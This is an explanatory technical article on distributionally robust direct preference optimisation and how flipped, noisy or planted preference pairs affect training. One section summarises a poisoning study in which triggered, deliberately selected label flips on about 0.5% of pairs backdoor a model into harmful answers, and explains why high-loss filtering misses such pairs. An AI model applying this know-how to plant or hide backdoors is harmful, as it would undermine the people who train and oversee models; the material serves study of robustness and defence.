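# Distributionally robust preference optimisation and its sensitivity to outliers

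## What does direct preference optimisation learn from, and what can be wrong with the data?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons. For each prompt, a person or another model has marked one of two responses as better, and training raises the probability of that response relative to the other. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO as a simpler alternative to the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF first fits a reward model to score responses, then trains the language model to produce responses that score well. DPO optimises the same objective in a single step, as a classification problem.

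Direct preference optimisation learns from preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two responses and a label indicating which response somebody preferred. The preferred response is called the chosen response and the other the rejected response.

### From a label to a loss

Learning from such pairs requires an assumption about how people choose. DPO uses the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, which dates from 1952. Each response has a hidden reward r, and a person prefers response 1 to response 2 with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). This probability is 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% when r₁ is higher by 1, and 95% when it is higher by 3. Under this model, people sometimes pick the worse response, and they do so more often when the two rewards are close.

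DPO also needs a reference policy. A policy here is just a language model regarded as a probability distribution over responses, and the reference policy is usually the model as it stood before preference training. RLHF maximises expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained policy has moved from the reference; a large β keeps the two close. The best policy under this objective has a known form,

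π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where x is the prompt, y a response and Z(x) a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Rafailov and colleagues solved this equation for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is expensive to estimate, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt. The Bradley–Terry model only needs the difference between two rewards, so Z(x) cancels. What remains is the margin of the pair:

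m = β · (log [π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − log [π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)]).

The margin is positive when training has shifted the policy more towards the chosen response than towards the rejected one, and negative when the shift goes against the label. Training normally starts from the reference policy, so every margin starts at zero. The pair loss is ℓ = −log σ(m) = log(1 + exp(−m)), and ordinary DPO minimises its plain average over all pairs.

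In this formula, β sets how far the policy has to move before a pair counts as well fitted. A margin of 2 requires a difference of 20 between the two log-ratios when β = 0.1, and a difference of 4 when β = 0.5.

The gradient of the pair loss is −σ(−m) times the gradient of the margin. The number σ(−m) is the gradient coefficient, and it decides how hard a pair pulls on the model:

| Margin m | Probability of the given label, σ(m) | Pair loss ℓ | Gradient coefficient σ(−m) |
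|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −3 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.95 |

If the margin gradients are equally long, the pair at −3 contributes a gradient eight times as long as the pair at 2 does. Rafailov and colleagues regard this weighting as a strength of the method, and they report that the language model can degenerate without the coefficient. When the labels are right, the weighting makes sense because it focuses training on the pairs that the model still gets wrong. But the coefficient depends only on the margin m, and a wrong label can make m large and negative as easily as slow learning can.

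### What can be wrong with a pair

The simplest fault is a flipped pair, whose label names the worse response as the preferred one. For example, an annotator might choose Sydney over Canberra as the capital of Australia. The share of flipped pairs in the data is the flip rate. *ROPO* (2024), a paper on noise-tolerant preference training, models flips as random, with a fixed probability η that the label names the other response, whatever the pair contains. Experimenters usually create flipped pairs in the same way, by swapping the chosen and rejected responses at random. *PLC-DPO* (2026) uses flip rates from 5% to 30%, and *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) goes up to 40%. Because real mistakes are unlikely to be spread so evenly, *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also simulates flips that depend on the features of a comparison,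 and flips of clear-cut comparisons.

Nobody knows the flip rate of a real dataset, but agreement between annotators gives a rough idea. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) cites earlier reports of 76% agreement for summaries and 73% between annotators for general instructions. If independent mistakes caused every disagreement in the second case, each annotator would be wrong about 16% of the time. The true error rate is presumably lower, because people also disagree for other reasons.

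DPO assumes that labels follow a Bradley–Terry model, under which some labels favour the worse response. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes an experiment with 300,000 labels drawn from such a model, of which 33.6% favoured the response with the lower reward. The trend under study still held, with a slightly looser fit. This noise averages out over enough comparisons because the model already allows for it. Additional flips are the problem, especially on pairs where one response is plainly better.

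A forced choice between equally good responses is a milder fault. If two draft emails differ only in their greeting and the annotation form doesn't allow ties, the label is close to a coin toss and the best margin is close to zero. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports a simulation in which between 10% and 80% of the comparisons had a preference probability between 0.4 and 0.6. Regret, the shortfall from the best attainable reward, grew as the share of these comparisons rose. The experiment tested reward models, not DPO, but both are fitted to the same kind of comparison.

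Sometimes both responses in a pair are worthless. For example, two summaries may both invent the contents of an article, and the more fluent one is labelled as better. *DharmaOCR* (2026), which is about small models that transcribe documents, filters out pairs of two poor responses because neither is a reliable target. Wu and colleagues use "pointwise noise" to mean single texts that are incoherent or irrelevant, such as film reviews full of meaningless chatter, and "pairwise noise" to mean wrong rankings. They argue that DPO has some built-in resistance to pointwise noise. However, their experiments put the bad text into the earlier fine-tuning stage that produces the reference policy and left the preference pairs unchanged. The results therefore concern a poor reference policy and do not show that DPO can cope with worthless preference pairs.

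Planted pairs come from somebody who wants to change the model. An attacker who can submit feedback might write prompts that contain an odd phrase and mark as chosen whichever response recommends a certain product. The formal treatment of such attacks comes from robust statistics. In the strong contamination model, as defined in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025), an adversary inspects N clean samples and replaces a share ε, below one half, with arbitrary points. This is a much harsher assumption than random flipping, since the adversary can choose to replace the samples where a bad point does the most damage.

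Flipped labels, coin-toss labels, worthless pairs and planted pairs are all outliers because they do not follow the preferences the model is meant to learn. Better annotation would remove some of them, but *PORT* (2026) points out that large preference datasets are costly and laborious to annotate, so quality inevitably suffers. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that collecting more data is also unlikely to help. Models used as judges make errors, and human annotators are subjective and inconsistent, and may judge the same pair differently on another day.

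### Good pairs that look bad

A pair with a high loss is not necessarily an outlier; it may be a hard, correctly labelled pair that is needed for training. For example, a prompt might ask for a proof, with a long, correct response chosen over a short, wrong one. If most of the other pairs favour brevity, training on them will push this pair's margin below zero even though its label is right.

Many practitioners throw hard pairs away. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) reports why: with ordinary training, pairs whose responses have similar quality scores gave lower win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of instruction following, than pairs with a large gap. The work nevertheless argues for keeping them and changing the training. (The "margin" in its title is the gap between the quality scores, a property of the data, and not m, which changes as the model learns.)

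A minority preference pair can go against most of the data without containing a mistake. When a user asks for criticism, for example, most annotators may prefer a blunt answer, while those from a culture with different manners prefer a tactful one. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement as noise when it comes from inattention or unclear guidelines, and as signal when annotators have to draw on their own beliefs and experience. Disagreement of one kind or the other is common. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that annotators diverged on about 39% of the roughly 10,000 pairs in MultiPref, a dataset with several human judgements per pair.

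The cause of a disagreement usually can't be recovered afterwards, because a typical DPO dataset holds one label per pair and no record of who gave it or why. MultiPref is unusual because two crowdworkers and two experts labelled every pair. *Whose Gold?* (2026) notes that few datasets keep each annotator's label, and that in PRISM, another well-known collection, no two people rate the same item.

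If the Sydney label, the long proof and the tactful answer all have m = −3, each has a loss of 3.05 and a gradient coefficient of 0.95. A method that uses only the loss must treat the three alike, although ideally it would discard the first, learn the second, and give the third whatever weight its group deserves.

### Two meanings of "robust"

Researchers have tried to improve on the plain average with distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). Instead of the average loss on the training data, DRO minimises the largest expected loss over a whole set of distributions near the data. For DPO the problem is

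min over π of max over Q in U(ρ) of E_Q[ℓ], where U(ρ) = {Q : D(Q, P̂) ≤ ρ}.

P̂ is the training data with equal weight on every pair, and D is a measure of distance between distributions. U(ρ) is the ambiguity set, with radius ρ. With a suitable D, the set contains only the training data when the radius is zero, and the problem reduces to ordinary DPO. A larger radius gives an imaginary adversary more freedom to choose the data on which the policy has to do well.

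Distributionally robust preference optimisation is meant to prepare a model for distribution shift, a difference between the prompts or preferences in training and those met in use. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*. Preferences differ between regions and demographic groups and change over time, and standard methods tend to favour the majority preference in the training data. In one of their experiments, the training labels mostly reward text that expresses fear, and the evaluation then shifts step by step towards rewarding anger.

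Statisticians have long used "robust" in a different sense, to describe an estimate that a few corrupted observations cannot move very far. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the two senses by when the problem occurs. DRO hedges against a change that comes after the model has been fixed, so it takes a pessimistic approach and minimises the loss under the worst distribution in the set. Robust statistics deals with corruption that has already happened, which the statistician can try to undo. This approach is optimistic because it minimises the loss over both the model and the distribution, looking for a plausible clean version of the data.

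The two approaches can treat the same pair in opposite ways. In a set of ten pairs, nine with m = 2 and one with m = −3, the average loss is 0.42. The odd pair has a weighted coefficient of 0.095 in the gradient, against 0.107 for the other nine together. If a pessimistic adversary can double the weight of any pair, from 0.1 to 0.2, the worst-case loss is 0.71 and the odd pair's coefficient is twice that of the other nine combined. An optimist who may discard one pair in ten drops the odd one, and the loss falls to 0.13. Doubling the odd pair's weight is right if it represents a group of users who will be more common after release, but if it is the Sydney label, the extra weight goes to a mistake.

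Li and colleagues describe this sensitivity to outliers as an inherent weakness of DRO and insist on modelling data corruption and later distribution shift separately. They propose two checks for any method that claims to handle both. It should reduce to ordinary outlier-robust learning when there is no shift, and to ordinary DRO when the data is clean. They report that many existing formulations fail one or both checks.

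In preference training, the term "distributionally robust" covers methods that treat high-loss pairs in opposite ways. Xu and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both use it to describe their versions of DPO. KLDPO, one of the two methods that Xu and colleagues propose, gives a pair more weight the higher its loss, while Wu and colleagues' Dr. DPO gives it less.

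## How far can a few bad pairs move ordinary DPO?

Ordinary DPO weights every pair equally in the average loss, but the gradient coefficient σ(−m) is larger for pairs that the model ranks opposite to their labels. Pairs therefore differ in their effect on the model even before KLDPO or Dr. DPO changes any weights, so the baseline for judging both methods is the damage that bad pairs do under ordinary DPO.

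### The influence of a single pair

Statisticians use the influence function to measure the effect of one observation. Let θ* be the parameters that minimise the average loss on clean data. If copies of one pair s replace a share ε of that data, the minimiser moves from θ* to θ(ε). The influence function is the rate of this movement at ε = 0, so for small ε the parameters shift by about ε times the influence function.

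A formula follows from the fact that the gradient is zero at an optimum. With the added pairs, the condition is

(1 − ε) · E[∇ℓ] + ε · ∇ℓ(s) = 0,

where the expectation runs over the clean data. Differentiating with respect to ε at zero gives

influence of s = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(s) = σ(−m) · H⁻¹ ∇m.

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average clean loss, and measures how steeply that loss rises around the optimum. A pair's influence thus depends on its gradient coefficient, the gradient of its margin and the curvature of the loss.

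One example is a dataset that repeats a single comparison many times, with 88% of the labels favouring response A. If the model has one parameter θ, equal to the margin in favour of A, the optimum is θ* = 2 and the curvature is 0.88 × 0.12, or about 0.105. A pair labelled as favouring B has a margin of −2, a coefficient of 0.88 and an influence of −8.4. If such pairs replace 1% of the data, the formula predicts that θ falls by 0.084, and the exact fall is 0.081.

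A method is redescending if a pair's influence falls to zero as the model contradicts its label more strongly. Plain DPO's coefficient instead rises towards 1, from 0.73 at m = −1 to 0.95 at −3, 0.993 at −5 and practically 1 at −10, so a pair keeps its influence however implausible its label becomes. This is still better than a squared loss, whose coefficient would keep growing with the error. Under DPO, a pair at −10 has hardly more influence than a pair at −3.

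Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, state as a formal result that DPO is not redescending. They consider a flipped pair and let the implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), of the response labelled as rejected go to infinity. They assume that training has reached the optimum, that the Hessian there is positive definite, so the loss rises in every direction, and that the gradient of log π(y|x) has length at most C and changes smoothly with the parameters. The coefficient then tends to 1, and the influence stays below 2C/L′, where L′ is a lower bound on the curvature.

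The printed proof has a gap because it derives only this upper bound. Showing that the limit isn't zero also requires a margin gradient that doesn't vanish for extreme pairs. This holds in simple cases, such as a model that has one adjustable score per response and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. There, the margin gradient is +β for the chosen response's score and −β for the rejected one's, whatever the margin. The gradient probably doesn't vanish in a large language model either, but the proof doesn't establish this.

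The other assumptions are idealised too. A network with billions of parameters usually has many directions in which the loss is flat, and DPO runs often stop after one to three passes over the data, well before reaching an optimum. The influence function describes an infinitesimal share of contamination, so it poorly predicts what happens when 20% of the labels are wrong. The main conclusion, that plain DPO limits the coefficient of a contradicted pair but never reduces it, does not depend on any of these assumptions. Fujisawa and colleagues designed their method, Hölder-DPO, to be redescending.

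### What the coefficient leaves out

A coefficient below 1 doesn't usefully limit a pair's influence, because the margin gradient depends on the two responses. In the simplest case, the policy's score for each response is linear in a feature vector ψ, and the margin gradient is β · (ψ(chosen) − ψ(rejected)). Two emails that differ only in their greeting have similar features, so even a coefficient of 1 produces a small update. A detailed answer and a one-line refusal differ much more. If their feature difference is forty times as long, a flipped label on that pair produces an update forty times as large as one on the emails at the same margin.

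*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) uses this quantity to identify dangerous pairs. It scores each pair by β times the length of the feature difference and sets the pair's weight according to the score's rank. The score doesn't depend on the current margin and stays the same when the label is flipped, so it measures how much harm a wrong label could do but gives no evidence about whether the label is wrong.

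In a language model, the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, and so is its gradient. Long responses can therefore have much larger gradients than short ones. The constant C in the formal result has to bound the largest gradient of any response in the data, which makes the bound 2C/L′ very loose for most pairs.

The influence of a contrary pair also depends on the curvature. If 98% of the labels in the earlier example favour response A, instead of 88%, the optimum rises to θ* = 4. The coefficient of a contrary pair only increases from 0.88 to 0.98, but the curvature drops to 0.018, so the influence goes from −8.4 to −56. Replacing 1% of the data with contrary pairs now lowers θ by 0.45. When nearly all labels agree, the well-fitted pairs have tiny coefficients and do little to offset the few that disagree. However, the model still prefers A, and the probability it gives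 to A's label only falls from 98.2% to 97.2%.

Computing H⁻¹ exactly is impractical for a language model, so researchers approximate it or leave it out. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) reports that approximate influence is a promising way to filter noisy pairs when training a reward model. A simpler score based on gradient similarity was better at finding helpful pairs, but possibly worse at finding harmful ones. Even the approximations take a lot of compute, and the experiments covered only one small dataset.

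### Two votes out of 57,477

Influence is much easier to calculate for a plain Bradley–Terry ranking, which has one score per competitor. Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two language models, has used such a ranking for its leaderboard. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the order. They used an influence approximation to find candidate votes, then removed them and refitted the ranking. The reported changes are therefore exact, although the search may miss smaller sets.

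Removing two of 57,477 votes replaced the top model, GPT-4-0125-preview, with GPT-4-1106-preview. Removing three changed which models were in the top five. In the two votes that changed the top model, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. A strong language model used as a judge rated both votes as atypical. Both labels contradicted the fitted ranking, so the two pairs had negative margins and coefficients above one half.

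Other datasets were more robust. On MT-bench, where experts compared answers to 80 carefully designed questions, Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of 3,355 votes to change the top model. The quality of the questions and annotators may explain part of the difference, but the gap between the leading models also matters, because a smaller lead takes fewer removals to reverse. Rankings outside AI can be sensitive too. Removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games changed the top-ranked team.

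These numbers describe the worst possible choice of votes, and a random pair of votes would almost never change the leader. Huang and colleagues mention earlier work in which replacing 10% of the votes with arbitrary labels moved two models by up to five ranks. A ranking also exaggerates small movements, because a tiny shift can reverse the order of two nearly equal scores. The result doesn't imply that two pairs out of 57,477 can noticeably change a policy trained with DPO. But in DPO too, a handful of comparisons can decide between nearly equal alternatives, and surprising comparisons are likely to be among them.

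### Random flips and flips with a common feature

The effect of many bad pairs depends on whether their margin gradients point in the same direction. A hundred margin gradients of length 1 add up to a vector of length about 10 if their directions are unrelated, and of length 100 if they all point the same way.

*PORT* expresses the effect of flips as a gradient bias, the difference between the expected gradient on noisy data and the one on clean data. If η(z) is the probability that pair z is flipped, the bias is

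E[η(z) · (∇ℓ(flipped z) − ∇ℓ(z))].

For DPO this simplifies further. The gradient is −σ(−m)∇m for the correct label and σ(m)∇m for the flipped one. Since σ(m) + σ(−m) = 1, flipping a label changes the gradient by ∇m, and the bias is E[η(z)∇m(z)]. A flip on an easy pair therefore changes the gradient by the same amount as a flip on a hard pair if their margin gradients are equal.

With random flips, η is the same for every pair, and the bias is η times the average margin gradient. This weakens the preferences learned from clean data but doesn't reverse them as long as η is below one half. If annotators would choose response A with probability p, the noisy labels favour A with probability (1 − η)p + η(1 − p), which is above 50% whenever p is. For example, with p = 95% and a flip rate of 20%, the observed share is 77% and the best margin falls from 2.94 to 1.21, so A is still preferred.

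This calculation assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit every comparison. With finite data, some wrong preferences survive by chance, and a large network can memorise individual flips, so DPO does get worse in experiments with random flips. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) follows the decision boundary during training and uses its path to bound the error on new data, so its theory doesn't rely on reaching the optimum. The analysis covers DPO and related losses trained on a fixed dataset, but neither losses designed for noisy labels nor training in which new feedback arrives along the way.

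Some label flips are fairly harmless even though their probability depends on the pair. *PORT* also considers labels drawn with probability σ(α · Δr), where Δr is the true difference in reward and a smaller α means more confusion. Most of the errors fall on pairs with similar rewards. This is still a Bradley–Terry model, with every reward difference multiplied by α, so DPO's optimal margins shrink by the same factor and the order of the responses doesn't change.

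Flips that share a feature differ from random flips because the flip rate can exceed one half where the feature occurs. Suppose an annotation team misreads its guidelines and, on every medical question, marks the answer that recommends seeing a doctor as worse. If medical questions make up 5% of the data, the overall flip rate is 5%, but the rate on medical questions is 100%. The other pairs contain little information about when to recommend a doctor, so they can't correct the mistake. A policy that fits this data well will learn the reversed preference. We therefore can't infer much about the damage from the average flip rate, and a test with random flips can make a method look safer than it is.

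### Small shares of planted pairs

A deliberate attacker can create the shared feature. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, tested this on 42,537 pairs from Anthropic's harmlessness data, with three models of about 7 billion parameters. In the backdoor version, all flipped pairs have the same trigger in the prompt. The attack succeeds if the trained model gives harmful answers when the trigger is present.

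The study compared randomly chosen pairs with pairs that a model trained on clean data fitted with the largest margins. Flipping the second kind produces the pairs that such a model contradicts most strongly. GPT-4 then rated the harmfulness of answers to 200 test prompts from 1 to 5. For Llama 2 7B, the ratings were as follows:

| Share of pairs flipped | Random, 2 passes | Selected, 2 passes | Random, 5 passes | Selected, 5 passes |
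|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.99 | 1.79 | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 1.99 | 2.09 | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 1.98 | 2.50 | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 2.45 | 4.18 | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 3.98 | 2.93 | 4.32 |

After five passes over the data, flipping a selected 0.5% of pairs (about 212) had roughly the same effect as flipping a random 4%. The paper's headline claim that half a percent is enough is based on this result, but the same share had almost no effect after two passes, so the claim depends on fairly long training. The ratings are noisy, since 5% of random flips scored lower than 4% after five passes. A second measure, based on a reward model trained on clean data, gives a similar result but puts 0.5% of selected flips somewhat below 4% of random ones. On Mistral 7B, that measure gave 1.62 for 0.5% of selected flips and 4.57 for 1%, which suggests that the threshold varies between models.

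A smaller β made the models more vulnerable, presumably because it lets the policy move further from the reference. The attack is limited in practice because selecting the pairs requires access to a model trained on the clean data, and the selected pairs differ between models. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5% of pairs, and Llama 2 shared almost none with either.

Without a trigger, the attack was far less efficient. Pathmanathan and colleagues had to flip 25% of the pairs, even when they selected which ones to flip, to match the effect of flipping 50% at random. Flipping half the pairs at random makes the labels uninformative, so this damage is severe, but it takes more than 10,000 bad pairs. The difference fits the account of shared features. On ordinary prompts, correct pairs far outnumber the flipped ones. With a trigger, only the flipped pairs contain the feature, so they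 make up 100% of the relevant pairs despite being only 0.5% of the dataset.

The same study then tried to find the planted pairs by their loss under a Mistral model trained on data with 5% poison. Removing the 10% of pairs with the highest loss missed most of the planted ones, whether the attackers had picked them at random or selected them deliberately. Removing the pairs with the lowest loss caught 60% of the selected ones but worked poorly for the random ones. The model had probably learned the trigger, which would give a planted pair a positive margin and a low loss, so that it no longer looked like an outlier. This is a serious problem for any defence that identifies bad pairs by their high loss, including a redescending one, because it only reduces the influence of pairs that the model still ranks opposite to their labels.

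### Very difficult pairs

Pairs with a high loss can also reduce performance when nobody has tampered with the labels. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, measured a pair's difficulty by its validation loss. They split the data in half, trained a DPO model on each half and recorded its loss on the other, then averaged the losses over three splits. Each loss comes from a model that wasn't trained on that pair, so memorisation can't make the pair look easy.

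They then trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on two datasets, UltraFeedback and a smaller one with better labels. On UltraFeedback, including the most difficult pairs lowered the AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 9.4%. Training on the easiest half of UltraFeedback, or the easiest 60% of the smaller dataset, worked better than training on all the pairs. Once the difficult pairs were removed, presenting the rest from easy to hard made little difference.

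Wrong labels could explain the decline. To test this, Gao and colleagues flipped the labels of the most difficult 40% of pairs in the smaller collection. The decline still occurred, so they conclude that label noise is not the main cause. The experiment supports a weaker conclusion, because flipping a whole group improves its labels only if more than half of them are wrong. If 30% of the difficult pairs were mislabelled, the flip would correct those and corrupt the other 70%. The larger drop on UltraFeedback, which is known to contain mislabelled pairs, suggests that labelling errors do contribute.

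Their preferred explanation is that some pairs are too difficult for a model to learn. The best share of the data to use rose from 64% for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model to 81% for the 14-billion-parameter one. If the difficult pairs were simply wrong, it would be unclear why a larger model should benefit from more of them.

The gradient coefficient probably explains only part of the harm in these experiments. Gao and colleagues used β = 0.01, so the margin reaches −3 only when the rejected response's log-ratio exceeds the chosen one's by 300. Unless the policy moves very far, all the coefficients stay fairly close to 0.5, and difficult pairs get only slightly more weight than easy ones. Pairs the model can't fit seem to do harm even without much extra weight.

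The case for discarding the difficult pairs is still weaker than the win rates suggest, because Gao and colleagues computed those rates with a single reward model, which applies the same standard to every answer. If some of the pairs recorded minority preferences, removing them could appear as an improvement under this evaluation.

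## How does a worst-case objective turn losses into weights?

In ordinary DPO, a pair's gradient coefficient never exceeds 1. A worst-case objective multiplies this coefficient by a weight that keeps growing with the loss. The imaginary adversary chooses this weight, which has a simple formula for the most common ambiguity sets.

### Deriving the weights for a Kullback–Leibler set

Suppose the adversary can only reweight the n training pairs. Pair i gets a weight q_i, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between these weights and equal weights may not exceed the radius ρ. The adversary's problem is to

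maximise Σ q_i ℓ_i, subject to Σ q_i log(n q_i) ≤ ρ and Σ q_i = 1.

The divergence is zero when every weight is 1/n and reaches its maximum, log n, when a single pair has all the weight.

The method of Lagrange multipliers turns the two constraints into penalties. With a multiplier τ for the divergence and μ for the sum, the function to maximise is

Σ q_i ℓ_i − τ · (Σ q_i log(n q_i) − ρ) − μ · (Σ q_i − 1).

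Setting the derivative with respect to q_i to zero gives ℓ_i − τ(log(n q_i) + 1) − μ = 0, and therefore q_i = (1/n) · exp((ℓ_i − μ − τ)/τ). Only ℓ_i differs between pairs, so the other terms cancel when the weights are scaled to sum to one:

q_i = exp(ℓ_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j/τ).

The multiplier τ is the temperature. If the losses of two pairs differ by τ, their weights differ by a factor of e, or about 2.7.

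Statisticians call this exponential tilting, and it isn't specific to preference data. *Distributionally Robust Rational Inattention* (2026), which applies worst-case reasoning to an economic model of limited attention, obtains the same weights as a special case of a rule for a family of divergences.

For DPO the formula becomes simpler, because ℓ = log(1 + exp(−m)) and so

exp(ℓ/τ) = (1 + exp(−m))^(1/τ).

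At τ = 1 the weight is 1/σ(m), the inverse of the probability that the model gives to the label. A label with a probability of 5% therefore gets 19 times the weight of a label with a probability of 95%. Multiplying the weight by the gradient coefficient σ(−m) gives exp(−m), up to normalisation. AdaBoost, a method for combining simple classifiers, weights its training examples with the same exponential and is notoriously sensitive to wrong labels. When a pair's margin falls from −3 to −10, its coefficient barely changes in plain DPO, but with worst-case weighting at τ = 1 it becomes about 1,100 times as large relative to that of a pair with a fixed margin.

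Substituting the weights into the adversary's problem gives its dual, in which a single number replaces the n weights:

max over Q in U(ρ) of E_Q[ℓ] = min over τ ≥ 0 of { τρ + τ log[(1/n) Σ exp(ℓ_i/τ)] }.

For any temperature τ above zero, the expression in braces is at least as large as the worst-case loss, so a badly chosen τ can only make the estimate too high.

Training also needs the gradient of the worst-case loss, which is the weighted sum −Σ q_i σ(−m_i) ∇m_i. The weights can be treated as constants here because they already maximise the expected loss, so a tiny change in them has no first-order effect. But training has to recompute them after each update because they depend on the policy. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey of the field, similarly notes that in classical applications such as stock-keeping, no single fixed distribution can replace the adversary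 when the worst distribution depends on the decision.

### How the radius sets the temperature

The temperature that solves the dual makes the weights' divergence from equal weights exactly ρ. Lower temperatures make the weights more unequal and increase the divergence, so a larger radius ρ means a lower temperature. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026), which reweights spans of text within responses, solves this one-dimensional problem at every training step.

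As the temperature τ goes to infinity, all the weights approach 1/n and the method becomes plain DPO. As τ goes to zero, all the weight moves to the pair with the highest loss. Xu and colleagues give a condition for this second limit, taken from Hu and Hong. If a share κ of the data has the highest loss, the best temperature is zero once the radius ρ reaches log(1/κ). With a single worst pair among n, the threshold is log n, which is 2.3 for ten pairs, 4.9 for a batch of 128 and 9.2 for a dataset of 10,000. They disregard this case because a reasonable radius almost never reaches the threshold when κ is close to zero.

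In an example with ten pairs, nine have a margin of 1 and a loss of 0.31, and the tenth is a flipped pair with a margin of −3 and a loss of 3.05. At τ = 1, the unnormalised weights are 1.37 for each ordinary pair and 21.1 for the flipped one. They add up to 33.4, so the flipped pair has 63% of the weight. Multiplying the normalised weights by the gradient coefficients, 0.27 for ordinary pairs and 0.95 for the flipped one, gives 0.10 for the nine ordinary pairs together and 0.60 for the flipped pair, or 86% of the total.

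| Temperature τ | Radius ρ | Weight of the flipped pair | Its share of the summed gradient coefficients | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (plain DPO) | 0 | 10% | 28% | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 16% | 40% | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 63% | 86% | 2.04 |
| 0.5 | 2.07 | 96% | 99% | 2.95 |
| Zero | 2.30 or more | 100% | 100% | 3.05 |

The flipped pair outweighs the other nine combined at any temperature below about 2.9. The update then moves the policy towards the wrong label if the flipped pair's margin gradient has the same length as each of the others and points in the opposite direction.

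These shares describe one update, and the long-run effect is milder because the weights change with the policy. Suppose all ten labels concern the same comparison, and nine of them favour response A. Plain DPO settles at a margin of log 9, or 2.20, in favour of A. With worst-case weights, a margin of θ makes the ratio between the total weight of the nine labels and the weight of the odd one 9 · exp(−θ/τ). The best margin is the logarithm of this ratio, so θ = log 9 − θ/τ, which gives

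θ = log 9 · τ/(1 + τ).

At τ = 1 the margin is half as large as in plain DPO, and the probability of A's label falls from 90% to 75%. At τ = 0.5 it falls to 68%. It approaches 50% as τ goes to zero but never drops below it, so worst-case weighting weakens the majority preference without reversing it. This holds only when the same comparison is repeated. A large model may instead lower the worst-case loss by memorising the flipped pair, and we can't predict from this calculation what else it will learn.

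The choice between fixing the radius and fixing the temperature also affects training. With a radius of 0.83, the worst of the ten pairs gets 63% of the weight even if its loss is 0.70 and all the others are at 0.69, because only the radius limits how unequal the weights may be. With the temperature fixed at 1, nearly equal losses give nearly equal weights. Training with a fixed temperature therefore starts out as plain DPO, since every margin is initially zero, and the weights spread out as the losses do.

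### Other ambiguity sets

The KL divergence is only one way to measure the distance from the training data. Another is the total-variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the weights and 1/n. If this distance is limited to ρ, the adversary moves a total weight of ρ from the pairs with the lowest losses to the pair with the highest loss. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) describes conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, as the expected loss in the tail of the distribution. If the tail is the share α of pairs with the highest losses, CVaR is the plain average over all pairs at α = 1 and approaches the largest loss as α shrinks. It corresponds to an adversary who can give each pair a weight of at most 1/(αn). *Worst-case sensitivity* (2020) calls this set of allowed weights a budgeted uncertainty set.

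The chi-squared set limits the squared differences between the weights and 1/n. The general dual for such divergences gives weights that rise linearly with the loss above some threshold. If the radius ρ is small enough that every pair keeps a positive weight, the worst-case loss is the average loss plus √(2ρ) times the standard deviation of the losses. The worst-case loss therefore penalises policies that fit some pairs much better than others.

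The table applies each set to the same ten pairs. In the chi-squared formula, η and λ are constants that make the weights sum to one and satisfy the constraint.

| Ambiguity set | Constraint | Weight in the worst case | Pairs that lose all their weight | Weight of the flipped pair | Its share of the gradient coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL, ρ = 0.5 | Σ q log(nq) ≤ ρ | Proportional to exp(ℓ/τ) | None | 50% | 78% |
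| Total variation, ρ = 0.5 | Half the summed absolute differences from 1/n is at most ρ | 1/n + ρ for the highest loss, otherwise 1/n or less | The share ρ with the lowest losses | 60% | 84% |
| CVaR, α = 0.5 | q ≤ 1/(αn) | 1/(αn) for the share α with the highest losses | All the others | 20% | 47% |
| Chi-squared, ρ = 0.5 | (1/2n) Σ (nq − 1)² ≤ ρ | (1/n) · max(0, 1 + (ℓ − η)/λ) | None for a small radius, the best-fitted pairs for a large one | 40% | 70% |

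The equal parameters don't make the rows comparable in strength, since a radius of 0.5 means something different for each distance. KL weights grow exponentially with the loss, and chi-squared weights grow linearly. Total-variation and CVaR weights depend only on how the losses rank, so the worst pair in a dataset gets the same weight whether its margin is −3 or −10. CVaR is the least exposed to a single outlier because it caps each pair's weight at 1/(αn). The total-variation adversary has no such cap and can give a single pair half of the total weight.

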